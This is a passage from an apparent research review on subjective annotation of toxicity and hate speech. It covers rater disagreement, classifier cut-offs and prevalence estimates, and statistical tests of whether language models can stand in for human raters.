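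Fifteen teams entered the 2025 competition, and several used language models. One team trained a model on more than 40 datasets in which raters disagreed, then put as many of a rater's earlier answers as possible into the prompt and asked the model to predict the next answer. Another used ten selected examples per rater. Both teams built the soft labels from their predictions of individual raters' answers. A third team added demographic traits to an older type of model and found that nationality and ethnicity helped most, whereas Orlikowski and colleagues found no significant improvement from demographic traits. Two of the competition's four datasets had only four raters in total, so a good result on them shows that a system can predict the answers of four particular people.

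### Which raters the models predict best

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, including the Berkeley hate speech corpus. Each algorithm learned from most of the ratings and predicted some of the rest. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the squared range of the scale.

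The algorithms did best on raters who tend to agree with others. The error rose by 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation by which a rater disagreed more than was usual in the dataset. On a scale from 0 to 100, that would increase a typical miss of 20 points to about 25. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that the algorithms tend to be biased towards people with popular opinions. Careless raters, who also often disagree with others, could explain the data too. The researchers did not use repeat ratings in their analysis, so they could not distinguish careless raters from people with unusual opinions. If most of the high-disagreement raters were careless, any algorithm would predict their ratings poorly, without harm to anyone.

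The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that people who share little data with such systems may not get worse predictions, but they did not test this by removing data.

They also suggest that dataset builders who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines would probably raise the scores, but partly by changing the task, as detailed guidelines did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

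### Objections to keeping every rater's view

Perspectivism holds that disagreement on subjective items is information that should be kept in the data and used in training and evaluation. This is difficult in practice because most datasets have few ratings per person and per item. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) reports earlier researchers' advice to use at least 12 to 15 raters per item, about three times as many as a typical comment in Civil Comments has. Models that borrow information from similar raters reduce the problem, and the result on number of ratings is mildly reassuring. But borrowing works worst for people whose views few others share, and these are the views perspectivists most want to preserve.

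Critics also worry that a dataset that keeps every answer treats careless answers as opinions. Fleisig and colleagues accept that perspectivist methods will see little use unless developers can check quality without discarding disagreement. They recommend testing raters on items so clear that nobody could reasonably disagree, and asking them the same question twice. These checks remove raters who click at random but keep those who consistently dissent, whereas removing everyone who disagrees with the majority excludes both groups. NUTMEG makes a similar distinction statistically for groups of raters. None of these checks would catch someone who consistently misreads the instructions.

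The hardest objection is that a website must still keep or remove each comment. Even if a classifier correctly predicts that 55% of people find a comment toxic, either decision will leave about half of all people unhappy. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Plank's observation that most perspectivist papers still test their models against majority labels. They reply that using a majority vote is also a decision about whose opinion counts, which developers seldom defend. They argue that medical questions should go to people with medical knowledge, that a community's rules should reflect all its members, and that for hate speech, experience of being a target can count as expertise.

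That reply justifies choosing the raters openly, but it does not settle the 55% case. Villate-Castillo and colleagues propose leaving such cases to people. Their model predicts how toxic a comment is and how much raters would disagree about it, with a margin of error for each prediction. Moderators choose how much disagreement should trigger a review. The moderator who reviews a comment is also one person with opinions, so this works best when the site has a written policy for moderators to apply.

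### Three uses of a score

A website or researcher may use a toxicity score to rank comments, decide which to remove, or estimate how common toxicity is. A classifier can be good enough for one of these purposes but not another.

Ranking requires only that worse comments get higher scores, which ROC AUC measures directly. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) compares several classifiers on 435 comments from Civil Comments, using majority labels. Perspective had a ROC AUC of 0.95, and a cheap commercial classifier that Yadav does not name had 0.79. Perspective was probably trained on these comments, so its ROC AUC may be lower on other comments. Five safety filters from four AI developers ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. Yadav attributes this to the filters' purpose, which is to catch clear violations rather than rank borderline comments.

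Removing every comment above a cut-off also depends on what the numbers mean. Let $C_{fn}$ be the cost of leaving up a toxic comment and $C_{fp}$ the cost of removing a harmless one. If $p$ is the probability that a comment is toxic, leaving it up has an expected cost of $C_{fn}\,p$ and removing it costs $C_{fp}(1-p)$. Removal is cheaper when $p$ is above

$$t^*=\frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fn}+C_{fp}}$$

A site that considers wrongly removing a comment three times as bad as missing a toxic one should use a cut-off of 0.75. Yadav uses the share of raters who call a comment toxic as $p$, and points out that a share of 0.5 then reflects a split in values rather than an even chance of being wrong.

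The cut-off works only if the score is close to the share of raters who call the comment toxic. When the unnamed classifier gave a score of 0.97, an average of 49% of raters had called the comment toxic. With a cut-off of 0.75, the site would remove comments that about half of raters accept. In a random sample of comments, the scores differed from the raters' shares by 0.33 on average. Yadav reduced this error to 0.13 by fitting a rising curve from scores to shares, which hardly affects the ranking of comments. Perspective's average error was 0.09 on the 435 comments.

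A site that sends uncertain comments to a moderator has to choose which kind of uncertainty to use. The classifier's confidence was no better than chance at finding comments that divided raters. Yadav did better by asking the classifier six narrower questions, such as whether the comment contained a threat or an insult, and measuring how undecided its answers were. But the classifier's confidence better predicted which automatic decisions would be costly. A site that wants to reduce costly mistakes should therefore send different comments for review than one that wants people to judge the contested cases.

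An update to a classifier can also make an existing cut-off unsuitable without changing how the classifier ranks comments. If an update lowers every score by 0.1, ROC AUC stays the same, but a site with a cut-off of 0.7 no longer removes comments that used to score between 0.7 and 0.8. Jigsaw's unnumbered updates to Perspective could have had this effect on any site that kept its old cut-off.

Estimating how common toxicity is requires knowing the classifier's error rates in the collection under study. If $\pi$ is the true share of toxic comments, and the classifier flags a share $a$ of toxic comments and a share $b$ of the others, the share it flags overall is

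$$f=\pi a+(1-\pi)b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{f-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic comments ($a = 0.80$) and 5% of non-toxic ones ($b = 0.05$). If 5% of comments are toxic, it flags 8.75% of all comments. If toxicity doubles to 10%, it flags 12.5%, a rise of only 43%. When the share flagged is $f$, the formula $(f - b)/(a - b)$ recovers the true share of toxic comments, as long as the error rates stay the same. If a forum's members write in a dialect that raises $b$ to 0.08, the classifier flags 11.6% of comments when 5% are toxic, and the formula with the old error rates gives 8.8%. A researcher could then overestimate the share of toxic comments in this community by about 76%.

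Averaging the scores does not avoid the problem, because a probability that is correct in one collection can be wrong in another. Suppose a Perspective score of 0.7 correctly indicated a 70% probability that a comment was toxic in the data Jigsaw used to normalise the scores, where half the comments were toxic. In a collection where 7.6% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, the same evidence would imply a probability of about 16%.

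To measure a trend over time, researchers need to score old and new comments with the same version of the classifier and have raters label a random sample from each period. They can do this with Perspective only until Jigsaw ends the service on December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old comments with it to check whether a published trend came from changes in the comments or from an update to the classifier.

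## Comparisons of language models with human raters

Language models now supply many of the labels that researchers and companies once bought from crowd workers. For *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled about 186,000 sentences by how positive or negative they are. A second model, GPT-5.5, gave the same label on 76% of a 1% sample (kappa 0.63). When the paper appeared, two trained raters were still labelling about 400 sentences to check the models against people.

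Language models are a new population of raters, so comparing them with people is another test of whether a score stays the same when the raters change. The comparison also tests the questions, because researchers normally validate a set of questions on people, and a model may respond differently to the same words.

### Nine models answer the hate speech questions

Sachdeva and Boudol gave nine models the ten questions from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The models labelled 5,990 comments once each, as well as 70 of the reference comments, which each had more than 200 human ratings.

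Sachdeva and Boudol first fitted the many-facet Rasch model to the language models' answers alone. The resulting scores ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The milder questions were also spaced similarly on both scales, but dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale. The two scales could therefore give different estimates of how much a policy reduced hatefulness.

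They then fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings and estimated each model's severity. The last column of the table gives severity as the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers, relative to GPT-5.4.

| Model | Severity | Relative odds of the higher answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 1.1 |
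| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 3.0 |

All nine models applied the labels more readily than the median human rater. In a wider set of 33 models, those with higher scores on an index of general ability tended to be more severe, meaning they applied the labels less readily (a correlation of 0.52). A team that switches to a newer model could therefore see the share of comments labelled hateful fall even if the comments stay the same.

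These differences in severity varied with the question, which makes them harder to correct than a constant difference. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 departed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicts. Chance would produce about nine at the loosest significance level that Sachdeva and Boudol mark. All nine models were more likely than predicted to call a comment hate speech, and most were less likely than predicted to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

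The writer of one comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people rated the comment as dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. Another comment was about violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models rated it as violent, but 75% of people and only one model rated it as calling for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the severe questions more literally. The genocide question is about the deliberate killing of a large group of people, so the literal answer may be the better one, and people may have used the question to show how much the comment appalled them. The study compares models against the human scale, but that scale is not necessarily correct.

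Question order also affected the models' ratings. When Sachdeva and Boudol moved the genocide question to the start and worked back towards the milder ones, most models became more severe. The change was significant only for the four models with the lowest scores on the ability index: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. For GPT-OSS, the odds of a higher answer fell by 46%. Kern and colleagues found order effects in people as well, so the problem is not unique to models. The reordered prompt also left out an example of dehumanisation, so order may not explain the whole shift.

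The models' severity also depended on which group a comment was about. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than other comments with the same human score, and most of them flagged comments about gay people less readily. The result for Muslims could mean either that the models were too sensitive to anti-Muslim comments or that the human raters were too lenient about them.

### High agreement on a scale that doesn't work

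On the reference comments, the nine models agreed on the violence question with an alpha of 0.76, compared with 0.70 for people. But in the models' answers to the larger set of comments, the thresholds between the question's five response options were out of order, so the options did not work as five steps. The same had been true of people's answers to the genocide question. A team that checked only agreement would miss this problem and keep the violence question as it was.

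Both results can hold at once because alpha measures only whether raters give the same or nearby answers. If all nine models answer "strongly disagree" for harmless comments and "strongly agree" for open threats, alpha is 1, even though none uses the three answers in between and the scale separates only two levels of violence. If they all choose "neither" whenever a threat is sarcastic, they still agree perfectly, but "neither" then indicates sarcasm rather than a moderate degree of violence.

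The reference comments also make a high alpha easy to reach, because the Berkeley team chose them to range from supportive speech to calls for genocide. In the full corpus, human raters' alpha on the same question was below 0.5.

### A test for replacing a rater

Many researchers justify using a model by reporting its accuracy against the majority label, but there is no agreed threshold for acceptable accuracy. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes testing instead whether the model represents a group of raters as well as the group's own members do.

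1. At least three people label a sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels the same items.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and compares that person's answers and the model's answers with everyone else's. If the others answered "toxic", "toxic" and "not toxic", an answer of "toxic" scores 2/3 and "not toxic" scores 1/3.
3. The researcher calculates $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the model scores at least as high as the person, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the person scores at least as high as the model. Ties count towards both.
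4. The model wins against that person if $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h-\varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when it would replace crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for making several comparisons. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

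A model can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. If it scores higher than a crowd worker on 150 of 1,000 comments, lower on 200, and the same on the rest, then $\rho^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho^h$ is 0.85. The model wins because the gap of 0.05 is significantly smaller than 0.1. With 100 comments in the same proportions, it would not win because the estimate of the gap would be too uncertain.

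Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, all of which now have successors. The last two can't process images. The table gives the results for prompts without worked examples.

| Task | Raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star rating of restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | Crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
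| Framing of climate articles | Skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Relation between two words | Crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | Skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Choice between chatbot conversations | Experts | 0 of 6 |

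With four examples in the prompt, two models also passed on summaries, so chatbot conversations were the only task on which no model passed. Reward models are trained on this kind of judgement. The failure may be partly due to a lack of data. GPT-4o did at least as well as the person it was compared with on 77% of items in both chatbot conversations and emotional support. It passed on emotional support, where each expert had labelled 640 items on average, but failed on chatbot conversations, where each had labelled 82.

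### What passing means when people disagree

None of the ten datasets concerns toxicity or hate speech. Low agreement among raters also makes the test harder to interpret. Inconsistent raters make the comparison noisier, so a model is less likely to win, but they are also easier to beat. When raters labelled the relation between two words, pairs of them agreed a third of the time, and the two models that passed matched the majority label on 38% and 39% of items. Passing there means that the model was about as good as another crowd worker, which is little evidence that its labels are right. Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to report the human raters' agreement alongside the result and to use a smaller allowance when agreement is low.

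When some labels are rare, a model can pass the test without ever using them. Raters gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, so a model that gave every summary the top score would pass. Similarly, a model that never flagged anything would probably pass on Civil Comments. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting the items so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

The test's main limitation for subjective items is that it favours the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model always gives the majority's answer. If 30% of people would call a comment toxic, a model that labels it "not toxic" does as well as any rater can, but replacing the raters with that model would remove the minority's answers from the data. They suggest giving extra weight to comments that a single rater flagged, or to raters from minority groups, which requires the researcher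 to decide whose answers deserve it.

The original test also requires each rater to label many of the same items, which crowd workers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. The model passes if disagreement rises by significantly less than 10%.

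Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and several small open models. Models passed in 95 of 201 cases when each used its best type of prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 datasets, the most of any model, but no model passed on Measuring Hate Speech. Sachdeva and Boudol's results suggest one reason. Krippendorff's alpha counts a difference in severity as disagreement, so models that apply labels more readily than people could fail even if they rank the comments well.

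In simulations of the newer test, a model that answers at random starts to pass when alpha among human raters falls below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Toxicity ratings, with typical alphas of 0.2 to 0.4, only just meet this threshold.

### Experts, crowds and models on empathy and sentiment

Another approach is to compare models with experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) does this using 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Three experts, a pool of crowd workers and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) answered 21 questions about the conversations. The questions came from four frameworks for assessing empathy, three already published and one introduced in the paper.

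The median alpha across the questions was 0.55 among experts and 0.60 among models. Gemini's agreement with the experts had a median weighted kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.58 between pairs of experts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models come close to experts and are more reliable than crowd workers. The comparison with experts slightly favours Gemini, because they compared it with the median of three experts' answers, which is less noisy than one expert's. If kappa is treated as a correlation, the Spearman–Brown and attenuation formulas predict that a fourth expert would agree with the three experts' combined answer at about 0.68.

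Gemini's agreement with the experts also tended to be higher on questions where the experts agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.67, against 0.17 for the crowd). Experts agreed well on behaviour visible in the text, such as giving practical advice (0.77), but poorly on whether a response communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). On questions like that one, the experts are a weak standard for any rater, and the person who described the problem might be a better judge.

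Human ratings are an even weaker standard when the raters are not experts. *A Battle of Opinions* (2025) compared how six people and three programs judged the sentiment of 100 tweets about Khayelitsha, a township in Cape Town. The people struggled to agree, so the researchers used their majority vote as the standard for the programs. RoBERTa matched it better than TextBlob and VADER, two older tools that score words from a list. With so few raters and so much disagreement, six other people might have produced a noticeably different majority.

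The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), people labelling evaluative language reached an alpha of at most 0.38. Of three models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families, Qwen had the highest accuracy, but Llama had higher average agreement.

### Consistency and validity

The strongest arguments for model raters are cost and consistency. In Wang and colleagues' (2026) study of harmful online content, models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families reached a mean alpha of 0.70, higher than that of the crowd workers. One model can label every item, so differences in severity between raters no longer affect which comment scores higher, but this consistency lasts only as long as the team keeps the same version of the model. Asking a model the same question in several forms is cheap, so teams can measure how much the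 form matters, which few could afford to do with people.

A rater can be consistent and still be wrong. In *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3 Sonnet judged 20 times whether one sentence follows from another. Its runs agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.96, but its majority answer agreed with the majority of five people at 0.72. Although the five people agreed among themselves at a similar level, 0.70, this does not show that the model performed as well as a person, because the two majorities should have agreed at well over 0.9 if the model and the people had differed only through random error. Most of the disagreement is therefore systematic, and more runs would not remove it.

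Elangovan and colleagues found that the model compared best with human raters on the items where the raters disagreed most. On those items, alpha was 0.04 among the raters and 0.37 between the raters' majority label and the model's majority label. Where all five raters agreed, the model's alpha with them was only 0.83. The researchers conclude that noisy human labels create an illusion of human-level performance. Even random labels can benefit from this noise. If two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question, a random answer always matches one of them, so on such questions it agrees with raters more often than they agree with each other. The 0.83 is weaker evidence against the model than it appears, because choosing items on which five raters agreed guarantees perfect agreement among those five, and a sixth rater would sometimes have disagreed.

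Repeated runs of a model are also a poor measure of how people differ. If half of people find the mayor comment toxic and a model answers "not toxic" in 24 of 25 runs, a soft label built from those runs puts toxicity at 0.04 instead of 0.5. Adding other models may not help much if their training text was similar. Omar and colleagues offer a version of their test for researchers who want to keep the variation between people. A model fails this version if it raises agreement by more than the allowance.

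They also tested models separately against 13 demographic groups of raters in DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations. Four models passed against the whole pool of raters: GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma, which is much smaller than the best commercial models, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. The pooled result did not show these failures, though some could reflect uncertainty rather than a real mismatch, because a single group supplies fewer ratings than the whole pool.
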